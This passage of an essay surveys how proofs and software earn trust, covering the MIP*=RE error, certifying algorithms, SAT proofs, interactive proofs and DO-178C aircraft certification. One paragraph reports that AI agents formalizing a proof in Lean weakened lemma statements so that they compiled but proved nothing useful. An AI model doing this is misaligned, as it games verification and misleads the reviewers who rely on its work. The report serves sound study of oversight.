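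Kallel and El Louadi express this as a limit on how many statements experts can audit. If the experts in a field have *H* hours a month for auditing and each statement takes *a* hours, they can audit at most *H*/*a* statements a month. With 100 hours available and 20 hours per statement, they can audit at most five a month, however many proofs arrive.

Two announcements are a small sample, and the Connes dispute is an odd choice of evidence. Kallel and El Louadi say that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, a proof that the kernels accept settles that complaint, leaving open only whether the other definitions are right. The dispute does show how few people could say this with authority. Kallel and El Louadi also treat *a* as roughly constant, but the Riemann hypothesis took almost no new expert time because its definitions were already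 in Mathlib. Shared definitions are slow to build, but each one raises the limit for every later theorem that uses it.

### The gap behind MIP* = RE

If readers make proofs reliable, a theorem that specialists have refereed, used and built on for years should be fairly safe to trust. One test of this is MIP* = RE, a theorem in quantum computing that Zhengfeng Ji and four co-authors announced in 2020. It concerns a verifier with limited computing time who questions two provers with unlimited computing power. The provers can't communicate, but they share entangled quantum particles, which let them coordinate their answers in ways that provers without entanglement can't. According to the theorem, if a computer program eventually halts, these provers can convince the verifier that it does, no matter how long the program runs first.

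The proof relied on a 2016 paper by Thomas Vidick, one of the five, about a low-degree test. In such a test, the verifier asks about a few points and lines to check whether both provers are evaluating the same simple polynomial. Vidick had argued that entangled provers could not pass often by cheating. In his *Erratum*, he explains that he carried out a step of the induction incorrectly, and that the mistake invalidates the proofs of the paper's main results. According to *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), four later results, including MIP\* = RE, had depended on the faulty analysis.

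So the theorem had gone through most of the process that De Millo and colleagues describe. Referees had accepted it, and specialists had used it to prove bigger results. But using a theorem exposes an error only if someone notices a contradiction, which may never happen if the claim is plausible but its proof is bad.

The process also worked in the end, because people found the mistake and repaired most of the damage. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum soundness of the classical low individual degree test*, analysed a weaker test that limits the degree in each variable separately, which was enough to restore the proof of MIP* = RE. The blog Computational Complexity (2020) reported the gap and the repair together a little over a week later.

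The replacement proof also contained errors, though its authors could be expected to take care after the first one broke. Lu and colleagues, including Ji, later had AI agents formalize it, which took 63 days and 126,367 lines of Lean. They recorded 25 places where the formal and published versions initially disagreed. Some were faults in the formal version, but others were errors in the published proof. Two side conditions in the theorem needed correction, and several error bounds contained bad arithmetic or misused an earlier result. One step replaced one measurement with another and left the error unchanged, although the proposition cited there adds a term. The theorem holds with corrected conditions, and the final bound is better than the published one. Vidick has since used this Lean library to complete a formal proof of MIP* = RE itself.

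The same project shows why the agents and the kernel still need human oversight. At the end of April only one explicit gap remained in the code, yet 114 of the 283 declarations linked to the paper were still unfinished. When a proof was hard, agents sometimes changed the statement. One lemma was supposed to produce a projector (a basic kind of quantum measurement) close to a given measurement. The agents' version allowed a trivial projector on an unrelated space, so it compiled but was useless for the next step. Reviewers had to compare the statements with the paper, and one of the paper's authors audited the final theorem.

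On this evidence, the first complaint is wrong about a proof's steps but right about its statement. Human readers missed a broken induction for about four years and then missed smaller errors in its replacement, just as the referees of the Kepler conjecture's proof had missed an incomplete argument. If several proof-checking kernels have accepted a proof and experts have vetted its statement, it is more likely to be correct than an ordinary published proof, even if nobody has read it. Readers are better at judging which theorems are true than at checking steps. The Kepler conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups both survived formalization, though people tend to formalize famous results that were already well trusted.

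### What understanding adds to a verdict

Knowing that a theorem is true has some value even without knowing why. Maurer remarked in 1979 that mathematicians already relied on the Riemann hypothesis as if it were true. If a proof nobody understood established the hypothesis, the theorems that assume it would no longer be conditional on it. DeMillo and Lipton are therefore too harsh when they say that a proof that teaches nothing has effectively zero utility. But mathematicians usually want much more from a proof than assurance that its conclusion is true.

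One thing mathematicians want is new concepts. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem of his that was almost embarrassingly easy to prove once he had found the right definitions, which was the hard part. He used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture in his field, and other mathematicians developed the same concepts into a 700-page book. He would have learned nothing from a machine merely confirming that his theorem was true, because he had been sure of it from the moment he thought of it.

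People who understand a proof can also improve on it. The five mathematicians who worked through the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture traced its main ideas to earlier work in other areas, and one of them, Will Sawin, later supplied an explicit constant. Terence Tao, quoted in the Zulip Chat Archive, says that machine-generated proofs can be completely correct and still lack the "penumbra" of insight that people gain while finding a proof. McBurnett reports that Tao has since urged mathematicians to give less credit for proving a result first and more for digesting it, so that each result eventually gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

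STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each 2027 submission to include a video in which an author explains the work, as evidence that they understand it. The program committee introduced the requirement because AI has made it much easier, according to *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A video can reveal that an author has no idea how the proof works, but it is a poor way to find a small error such as a wrong sign, which the proof checker Lean is better at catching.

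People can shorten a proof without understanding it better. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that volunteers trimmed about a fifth of the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis before Sernau's much shorter version replaced it. More than 2,000 further changes then removed only 1.5% of the declarations the theorem depends on. Dehaye, who once worked on the zeta function, thinks further progress needs a bigger step than tidying, and still does not find the proof elegant.

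However, formal work sometimes produces new results. Lu and colleagues obtained a list of corrections and a better bound than the published one.

Understanding also helps people notice that they have asked the wrong question. Suppose someone in 1750 had owned a proof assistant and had defined solids as having no holes. The kernel would have accepted a proof of Euler's formula, and mathematicians could have stopped there. Those who asked why the formula held found that it fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, which led to the more interesting question of what *V* − *E* + *F* measures. For surfaces in one piece, it counts holes, and it became one of the basic tools of topology.

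Maurer expected something similar with verified programs. The remaining bugs would be behaviours nobody had thought to rule out, such as sending a customer a cheque for $0.00. A verifier would pass that program because it meets its specification, but someone who understood what the cheques were for would have stopped it.

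## Answers that are easier to check than to find

Maurer wanted a verifier to show that a program works for every possible input. People who use a program often only need to know that its answer was right this time, which can be much easier to establish. Some programs deliver each answer with extra data, called a certificate, that lets a far simpler program confirm the answer. The multipliers that an outside solver supplied for Flyspeck's linear programs were certificates.

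### Programs that justify their output

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher turned to certificates because of a bug. Their software library LEDA included a test for whether a graph (a set of points with lines between some of them) is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it with no crossings. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues recall in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010) that finding the mistake took some days. The programmer had implemented a sound algorithm wrongly, and users had believed the output partly because they knew the algorithm was sound.

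When the program reported that a graph was planar, it already supplied an embedding, which amounts to a drawing. Mehlhorn and Näher decided that "non-planar" should come with evidence too. By a theorem of Kazimierz Kuratowski, every non-planar graph contains one of two small patterns, and the new program identifies one. The first pattern has five points, with a separate path between every two of them. It cannot be drawn without crossings, because by Euler's formula its five points and ten lines would have to divide the paper into seven regions. Each region must have at least three lines around it, and each line borders at most two regions, so ten lines are enough for only six regions.

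Users who follow this argument can accept the answer without knowing why every non-planar graph contains one of the patterns or how the program found it. McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm certifying if it produces such a certificate with every output, and they know of more than a hundred such algorithms. They require that the checker be simple and that users can easily understand why a valid certificate proves the answer.

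Certificates help most when the algorithm is complicated. In a kidney exchange, each patient has a willing donor with the wrong blood type, and two patient–donor pairs can sometimes swap donors. Suppose eight pairs enrol and a program finds three swaps, leaving two pairs out. Jack Edmonds's algorithm for this problem is hard to follow, but it also produces a proof that no more swaps are possible. For example, the proof might show that every possible swap either involves pair A or takes place within one group of five pairs. Pair A can take part in only one swap, and the group of five allows at most two, so three is the maximum.

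With this arrangement, *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out, an error goes unnoticed only if the program is wrong and the checker also accepts an invalid certificate. Proving the checker correct reduces the second risk. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) develops a method for this, because verifying the complicated graph programs themselves was intractable.

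Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995) covers programs that supply no certificate. Their checkers run the same program again on related inputs and look for inconsistencies. Suppose a program reports that two graphs, G and H, differ in more than the names of their points. The checker tosses a coin to pick G or H, shuffles the names, and asks the program whether the result is the same as G apart from the names. If G and H differ, a correct program always answers yes when G was picked and no when H was picked. If they are the same, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal which one was picked, so the program's answer matches the pick only half the time. The probability that a wrong report passes ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

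### Freivalds' test

Rūsiņš Freivalds had used randomness in a similar way in 1977 to check the product of two matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Each entry of the product comes from multiplying a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, number by number, and adding the results. Suppose a program claims that A times B is C:

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8         43 51
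```

The last entry is wrong, since 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 is 50. To test the claim without recomputing the product, the checker picks a column *r* of random zeros and ones. It multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times *r*. For 2 × 2 matrices there are four possible choices of *r*:

| *r* | B*r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
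| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

The test misses an error at most half the time, however large the matrices are. If C has a wrong entry in column *j*, and every number in *r* except the *j*th is held fixed, changing the *j*th number from 0 to 1 changes the discrepancy in the wrong entry's row by exactly the size of the error. The discrepancy therefore can't be zero in both cases. Twenty independent rounds miss an error with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

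Each round of Freivalds' test multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 3*n*² steps for *n* × *n* matrices, according to *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017). Multiplying the matrices by the school method takes about *n*³ steps. When Freivalds published his test, the best known method took about *n*^2.81 steps, as *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) notes. Many researchers came to expect that the best possible methods would take close to *n*² steps, which would have left checking with almost no advantage for very large matrices. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI proved that the best possible methods take about *n*^2.25 steps. Checking is therefore easier, though by less than it once seemed. When *n* is 10,000,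 *n*^2.25 is only ten times *n*². The difference is larger with the methods people actually use. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) reports 0.65 seconds to multiply two matrices with 2,048 rows and 0.01 seconds to check the product.

The producer must not know *r* in advance. A program that could predict that the checker would pick (1, 0) could put any values in the second column of C and still pass. The test also saves no work when the computation takes as few steps as the check. *Maverick* (2026), a scheme for checking language-model calculations that a user has handed to someone else's computer, has this problem because multiplying a matrix by a single column takes only about *n*² steps.

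### Proofs that no solution exists

Many puzzles have solutions that are easy to check, but confirming that a puzzle has no solution is much harder. Issai Schur asked how far one can colour the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with *k* colours without giving *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* the same colour (*a* and *b* may be equal). The largest number reachable is the Schur number S(*k*). *A new lower bound for the sixth Schur number* (2026) shows that S(6) is at least 537 by printing a colouring of the numbers up to 537. A computer can test the roughly 72,000 sums in a fraction of a second. Proving that S(6) is exactly 537, if it is, would mean ruling out every six-colour colouring of the numbers up to 538.

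People usually give such problems to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a list of yes-or-no constraints has a solution. If there is no solution, the solver can write out a proof as a list of further constraints, ending in a contradiction. For each new constraint, a checker assumes the opposite and follows the forced consequences. If they break an existing constraint, the checker adds the new constraint to the existing ones.

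The proof that S(2) is less than 5 has two lines. The first is "1 is not red". The checker assumes that 1 is red. Since 1 + 1 = 2, 2 must be blue, and since 2 + 2 = 4, 4 must be red. Then 3 and 5 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 4 = 5. But 2 + 3 = 5, so 2, 3 and 5 cannot all be blue, and the checker accepts the line. The second line is the contradiction. With 1 now blue, the same sums force 2, 3 and 5 all to be red, so the checker accepts this line too.

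In the standard format, DRAT, a proof can also include a line that rules out some solutions, as long as at least one would remain if any existed. This allows arguments from symmetry, such as assuming at the start that 1 is red because the two colours are interchangeable. A newer format, LRAT, adds hints that list which constraints to use and in what order (here, the five sums). Without hints, the checker has to search for those constraints. *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026) reports that checking the largest DRAT proof was projected to take over 50 days. Another solver produced a proof of the same result with hints, and a formally verified checker checked it in 50 minutes.

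These proofs can be enormous:

| Result | Size of proof | Processor-hours to find | Processor-hours to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean Pythagorean triples (2016) | almost 200 terabytes | 35,000 | 16,000 |
| Schur number five (2017) | over 2 petabytes | 123,000 | 316,000 |
| A van der Waerden number (2026) | 25.9 terabytes | 4,045 | 1,087 |

The boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can divide the positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains *a*, *b* and *c* with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. They split the problem into a million cases and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof was too large to share, so they published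 a 68-gigabyte file from which others could regenerate it.

*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) proves that S(5) = 160. Checking the proof, including converting it to LRAT, took more than twice as long as finding it. The LRAT checker, which plays much the same role as a proof assistant's kernel, is valuable because it is simple. It only follows hints in the proof, whereas a SAT solver uses many elaborate shortcuts. People had also proved the checker correct in the proof assistant ACL2.

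Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, goes further and turns such a check into a Lean theorem. His tool reads the proof while the solver is still writing it, so nobody has to store it. The result in the last row of the table is that any red-blue colouring of the numbers from 1 to 312 contains three equally spaced red numbers or eighteen equally spaced blue ones. When Szeider deliberately damaged proofs in thirteen ways, Lean rejected all of them. However, the theorems rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. He also checked 174 terabytes of proofs for a problem about empty hexagons among points in the plane, but an early version of the tool recorded the results in a form he could not combine into one theorem.

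Proofs are harder to audit later if nobody keeps them. Szeider found in August 2026 that the link to the 68-gigabyte file no longer worked. For *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026), a paper about majority voting, the researchers checked each proof, deleted it and published only a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. Anyone who doubts the result therefore has to repeat the computation.

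Some recent results have weaker support. *An upper bound of 60 for the Ramsey number R(3,3,3,3)* (2026) states that if lines join every two of 60 points and each line is given one of four colours, there is always a triangle of a single colour. The proof depends on 296,081 lists of constraints having no solution. Two SAT solvers reported that none of the lists has a solution, but the Lean version of the argument assumes this instead of proving it. The solvers' agreement would not reveal a bug they share or an error in the input given to both.

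### Interactive proofs

A certificate is a single message, but in an interactive proof the checker, called the verifier, asks a prover a series of questions, much as Blum and Kannan's checker does. The verifier has limited computing time but can make random choices. The prover has unlimited computing power but may be dishonest. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and a dishonest one must have very little chance of convincing it of a false claim, whatever strategy it uses.

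The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, is the standard example. It lets a verifier check a sum that has too many terms for the verifier to add up. In a small case, the prover claims that the values of the polynomial *g*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = 2*xy* + *yz* + *x* add up to 10 over all eight ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. To keep the numbers small, both sides calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

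1. The prover adds up the values for all choices of *y* and *z* but leaves *x* open, and sends the result, 8*x* + 1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 9, add up to 10. It then picks a random *x* between 0 and 100, say 5. Since 8 × 5 + 1 = 41, the prover now has to show that the values of *g*(5, *y*, *z*) add up to 41.
2. The prover leaves *y* open and sends 21*y* + 10. The values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 31, which add up to 41. The verifier picks *y* = 2, which gives 52.
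3. The prover sends 2*z* + 25. The values are 25 and 27, which add up to 52. The verifier picks *z* = 9, which gives 43.
4. The verifier works out *g*(5, 2, 9) itself. It is 20 + 18 + 5 = 43, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed that the sum was 12. It could not have sent 8*x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, so it would have had to send a false polynomial, such as 8*x* + 2. At *x* = 5 this gives 42 instead of the true 41, so the prover's next claim is also false. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false polynomial could have given the true value for at most one of the 101 possible choices of *x*. The same is true in the next two rounds, and in the last step the verifier calculates the true value and rejects the claim if it doesn't match. The verifier therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%. Replacing 101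 with a twenty-digit prime makes the risk negligible.

With 100 variables the sum has more than 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial. We can also turn logic into arithmetic by writing "*x* and *y*" as *xy* and "not *x*" as 1 − *x*. A list of constraints then becomes a polynomial that equals 1 for each solution and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the solutions. A prover could use this to show that a puzzle has no solution. Heule's main formula for Schur number five has 805 variables, so 805 rounds could in principle replace two petabytes of proof. But the prover would have to add up 2⁸⁰⁵ terms, which no real computer could do, whereas SAT solvers succeed by skipping nearly all the combinations.

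Adi Shamir extended the method to prove a theorem called IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that have an interactive proof with a verifier whose running time is at most some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem says that these classes are the same. They include, for example, whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. To write down a winning strategy, one might have to list a reply to every possible sequence of moves, but a prover can convince a verifier with far less. (The theorem also inspired proposals for AI systems to debate in front of a human judge.)

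Interactive proofs convince only the person who chose the questions. Someone who reads the record afterwards can't tell whether the prover knew the random choices in advance. Cryptographers often address this by computing each question from a hash of the prover's earlier messages, which adds an assumption about the hash function. General protocols tend to be slower than tests designed for a particular problem. In the 2018 comparison of matrix products, a general protocol by Justin Thaler took 2.89 seconds to check what the dedicated test checked in 0.01 seconds.

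### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea of certificates to programs in the 1990s. They considered a computer that has to run code from someone its owner doesn't trust. The owner could isolate the code or monitor it as it runs, but this slows it down. With proof-carrying code, the supplier instead sends a proof that the code obeys a safety policy the owner has published.

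Suppose the code filters messages arriving from a network, and the policy is that it may read only the message it is currently filtering. The host first works out from the code what must be true for every instruction to be safe. If the code reads byte 12 only after testing that the message has at least 64 bytes, the condition is that 12 is less than the length of any message that passes the test. A real program produces many such conditions, and some, especially those involving loops, are hard to prove. The supplier has to prove them, and the host only checks the proof.

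The host derives the conditions from the code it is about to run, so the supplier can't send a proof about a different program. If someone alters the code on the way, the proof will usually no longer fit and the host will reject the code. If the proof still fits, the altered code also obeys the policy. The host's owner has to trust the program that derives the conditions, the proof checker and the policy itself. The policy may leave out a great deal. For example, a filter that throws away every message would pass because it never reads anything it shouldn't.

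### Where certificates fall short

As with proof assistants, someone has to state the question formally, and a checker for SAT proofs can't verify that the constraints it is given describe the intended puzzle. Heule did not formally verify the program that wrote the constraints for Schur number five, because it was only about a dozen lines long. For Szeider's theorem about coloured numbers, Lean also checked that the constraints express the mathematical statement. *Certified computations on no-three-in-line problems* (2026), which is about placing points in a grid so that no three are in a line, repeated the smallest cases with a plain search that used no constraints.

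A certificate may also depend on an assumption about the input. McConnell and colleagues give the example of looking up a number in a sorted list. If the program reports that 50 is missing, it can show that 48 and 53 are next to each other. This proves the answer only if the list is sorted, and checking that would mean reading the whole list, which takes much longer than the search.

Some true answers may have no short certificate. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that an older proof format called resolution needs exponentially long proofs to show that *n* + 1 pigeons don't fit into *n* holes with one pigeon per hole. DRAT allows short proofs of this fact, but a better format may not always help. If the complexity classes NP and coNP are different, as computer scientists have long expected, then in any format that a computer can check quickly, the shortest proof that a puzzle has no solution is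 sometimes extremely long.

A certificate shows only that one answer is correct. The program that produced it may fail on the next input, and although the checker will reject that output, the user still has no answer. Even a program whose every answer passes can still do harm, because many problems have more than one correct answer. In the kidney exchange, the proof that three swaps are the maximum is valid whichever two pairs the program leaves out. A biased program could leave out the same patient every time, and the checker would accept every result.

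## How aircraft software is certified under DO-178C

Aircraft software has to work every time. A checker that rejects a wrong answer doesn't help an aircraft in flight unless a right answer follows, so manufacturers collect a large body of evidence about the software before the aircraft enters service. DO-178C sets out what that evidence should cover.

Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published DO-178C in December 2011 to update the 1992 version, DO-178B. It is guidance, not law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) as one way to show that software meets the regulations. A manufacturer may propose another way but has to convince the agency that it is equally safe.

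DO-178C consists mostly of objectives, such as showing that the source code complies with its requirements. It also describes activities for meeting each objective, but a manufacturer may substitute others if the regulator agrees. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes a team that wrote software in the most critical category in short repeated cycles, instead of finishing all the requirements before starting on the code. The project kept separate testing and documentation teams and met the same objectives. Umer reports 76% less effort per requirement than in a comparable traditional project, though comparing two projects can't show how much of the reduction came from the method.

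### From a hazard to a software level

Suppose a manufacturer is designing an airliner in which a computer opens a valve to move fuel from the right wing tank to the left one when the left one runs low. Before anyone writes code, safety engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft if this function failed. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that failure includes doing the wrong thing as well as not working at all. The computer might move the wrong amount of fuel or open the valve when it should be closed, which could unbalance the aircraft or leave an engine without fuel. Such malfunctions are often more serious than a loss of the function.

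The engineers grade each possible failure by its worst effect. The regulations require worse failures to be rarer, and the usual target for a catastrophic one is about one per billion flight hours. They also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. If the fuel computer looks too dangerous, the engineers can change the design, perhaps by adding an independent warning or a manual valve for the crew, and then repeat the analysis.

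They continue in this way through systems and subsystems until they reach components whose insides they no longer analyse for safety. For these they write requirements and insist that the component meet them. Software is one of these components, and the worst failure it could lead to sets its level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
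| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft can't continue to fly and land safely | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: discomfort, possibly injuries | 63 | 5 |
| D | Minor: some inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The counts of objectives at levels A to D come from *Making the Implicit Explicit*, by the NASA engineer Michael Holloway. The count for level C is probably one too high, because *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) lists seven objectives that level B adds to level C, which would leave level C with 62.

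An objective requires independence when someone other than the author must verify the work. A programmer who has misread a requirement will probably misread it again when checking the code, which is a simple case of correlated failure. At levels C and D, only quality assurance, which checks that the team followed its own plans and standards, has to be independent. Level B also requires independence for thirteen verification objectives, such as confirming that the algorithms are accurate and that the source code does what the detailed requirements ask. Level A requires it for twelve more objectives.

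### Tracing requirements to code and tests

Suppose the safety engineers decide that a malfunction of the fuel computer could stop both engines, so its software is level A. They give the software team a system requirement to keep the left tank above its minimum whenever the right tank can supply it. The team turns this into a high-level requirement for when the valve should open, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from directly. Testers run the compiled program against both sets of requirements.

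At each step the team records which item came from which. Brosgol and Comar (2010) explain in *DO-178C*, a set of conference slides, why these links have to work in both directions. Tracing every requirement to some code and some test shows that nothing is missing. The team also traces every piece of code back to a requirement to rule out unrequested features, which in an aircraft are behaviour that no safety engineer has considered.

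Sometimes the software team needs a requirement that doesn't follow from any higher-level requirement. For example, fuel sloshes in a tank, so the designers might decide to ignore any low reading that lasts less than two seconds. They have to report such a "derived" requirement to the safety engineers, who can judge whether the two-second delay matters. Otherwise, a programmer's sensible decision could invalidate the safety analysis without anyone noticing.

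People also review the items themselves. For high-level requirements at levels A and B there are seven objectives, which *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, a 2025 paper on collision avoidance software, shows as a checklist in a tracking tool. The requirements must:

- comply with the system requirements
- be accurate and consistent
- suit the computer that will run the software
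- be possible to verify
- follow the project's standards
- trace back to the system requirements
- contain accurate algorithms

The tool marks all seven as fulfilled. A tool like this can confirm that somebody filed a review, but not that the reviewer read carefully.

Level D software gets a much lighter check. According to the *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guide for its engineers, the 2011 revision dropped the level D objectives for developing low-level requirements and source code. The team still writes source code, but for its certification evidence it compares the finished program directly with the high-level requirements.

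Traceability replaces the question of whether the whole program is right, which nobody could answer, with thousands of questions, each of which one person can answer. Group theorists divided up the classification of finite simple groups in a similar way, but they relied largely on Gorenstein to keep track of the cases. An aircraft manufacturer instead has a written record that an auditor can search for missing links.

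### Modified condition/decision coverage

Tests can't cover everything a program might do, so DO-178C also requires a measure of how much of the code they have exercised. The measure gets stricter as the level rises. Suppose the code for the fuel valve contains this line:

`if (A and B) or C then open the valve`

A means that the left tank is low, B that the right tank has fuel to spare, and C that the crew has selected manual transfer. Each letter is a condition, and the whole expression is a decision. Level C requires statement coverage, where every statement runs at least once, so one test that opens the valve is enough. Level B requires decision coverage, where the decision must come out both true and false, so it takes two tests.

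Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, usually shortened to MC/DC. Testers also have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, while the others stay the same. Four tests do this:

| Test | A | B | C | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | opens |
| 2 | false | true | false | stays shut |
| 3 | true | false | false | stays shut |
| 4 | false | true | true | opens |

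Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 2 and 4 only in C. The valve behaves differently between the two tests in each pair, so these four tests show that each condition affects the outcome. Testing every combination would take eight tests. A decision with *n* conditions has 2ⁿ combinations but may need only *n* + 1 tests, so twenty conditions could take 21 tests instead of more than a million.

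The extra tests can catch mistakes that tests 1 and 2 miss. If the programmer forgets condition B and writes "A or C", tests 1 and 2 still pass, and they would be enough for level B. Test 3 fails because the valve opens when the right tank has no fuel to spare. But even four tests can't find every mistake. If the programmer writes an "exclusive or", the valve opens when either "A and B" or C is true but not when both are, and all four tests pass. In flight, if the crew selects manual transfer while the automatic condition is also true, the valve stays shut.

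According to Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, the committee behind DO-178B wanted people to explore the logic of level A software fully, but considered it impractical to test every combination. As a compromise, it adapted a method for testing hardware logic that three aircraft programmes had already applied to software.

Testers must write the tests from the requirements, not from the code. They run these tests, measure code coverage, and explain any code that didn't run. Brosgol and Comar list the possible explanations. A requirement or a test may be missing, in which case the team adds it. The code may be dead, meaning nothing can reach it, so the team removes it. Or it may be deliberately switched off, perhaps because it serves another model of aircraft, and the team has to show that it will stay off.

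Rushby finds three purposes in this objective. The obvious one is thorough testing. MC/DC also forces people to write detailed requirements. Nobody could derive test 3 from a requirement merely to keep the engines supplied with fuel, so the requirements need nearly the same branches as the code. Finally, MC/DC exposes code that seems unreachable, which matters because that code may be reachable in circumstances the requirements did not anticipate.

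Coverage measures only the code that exists. If nobody thought about what should happen when a fuel sensor sticks, there will be no requirement, code or test for it, and coverage can still be 100%.

### When a tool or a proof does the work

The tests above exercise a decision in the source code, but the aircraft runs the compiled code. At level A, if the compiler generates instructions that don't correspond to anything in the source, the team has to verify those instructions separately. Level A adds only this objective and MC/DC to the objectives for level B. People who rely on a Lean proof usually trust the compiler that built the checker, whereas a level A team has to examine part of its compiler's output.

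The same principle decides which other tools need scrutiny. If people verify a tool's output, they don't have to trust the tool. If they skip that verification, they have to qualify the tool, which means showing that it gives at least as much confidence as the work it replaces. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, describes how to do this. It has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The choice depends on the software level and on what a faulty tool could do, as these cases based on a table from EASA show:

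| Use of the tool | What a fault could do | For level A software | For level D software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating source code | Put an error into the aircraft | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
| Checking the software, where the result also justifies skipping another kind of check | Miss an error that the skipped check might have found | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Measuring test coverage | Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

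Nothing in DO-330 is peculiar to aircraft, and AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* points out that other industries may use it too.

Manufacturers have a strong financial reason to automate this work. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program-verification tool, puts the cost of certifying a complex level A system at more than $25 million over five or more years. Developers produce between 3 and 12 lines of code a day, at about $100 a line.

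DO-333, the formal methods supplement, lets a manufacturer replace some tests with formal proofs. A proof that the fuel code meets its requirement covers all eight combinations, so it would have caught the "exclusive or". For a proof to count, the requirement has to be in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must never report that a property holds when it doesn't. The team also has to justify its assumptions. A proof about source code assumes that the compiler and the processor behave as expected, so the team must still run some tests on the type of computer the aircraft uses.

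A proof can also fail to serve two of the purposes that Rushby identified, because it can show that the code meets every requirement even when the requirements are vague and the program contains extra code. Manufacturers who use proofs in place of coverage tests therefore have to show separately that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no extra code.

Before DO-333 existed, Airbus replaced tests of individual functions in some of the A380's software with proofs that the functions met their low-level requirements. Other teams use formal methods but keep all their tests. The developers of the collision avoidance software used both coverage testing and model checking, which automatically examines every state that a model of the system can reach.

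### Who does the checking

By the time the fuel software is finished, a safety engineer has judged how dangerous a failure would be. Someone has written the requirements and someone else has reviewed them. A programmer has written the code, and a colleague has compared it with the requirements. Testers have run it, and quality assurance staff have checked that everybody followed the plan. None of these people has to understand the whole program, because each vouches for a small part and relies on the others for the rest.

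The regulator relies on them too, since it doesn't have the staff to repeat their work. In the United States, Designated Engineering Representatives do much of the oversight. These engineers have FAA approval but work for the companies they oversee. Rushby concedes that this can look like a fox guarding a henhouse, but says that company engineers may know the system better than an outsider could, and that the arrangement puts more people to work on oversight. European authorities use their own services and charge the manufacturer a fee.

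Reviews normally take place after planning, during development, during verification and at the end. An early review can catch a bad plan before a team spends years following it. According to the FAA guide, the regulator's engineers read the plans, check whether the review checklists cover the right items, and examine the records that link requirements to code. They also ask whether the developer knows about faults in its tools and has dealt with them. They typically watch the developer show that it can rebuild the software from its archive.

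Regulators see much of the evidence only if they ask for it. The manufacturer submits a few documents, including the plan and a final summary, and keeps the rest available. The FAA can also choose not to take part in the process. Under its *AC 20-115D*, the manufacturer can then treat the objectives about liaison with the regulator as met once it has produced the required documents.

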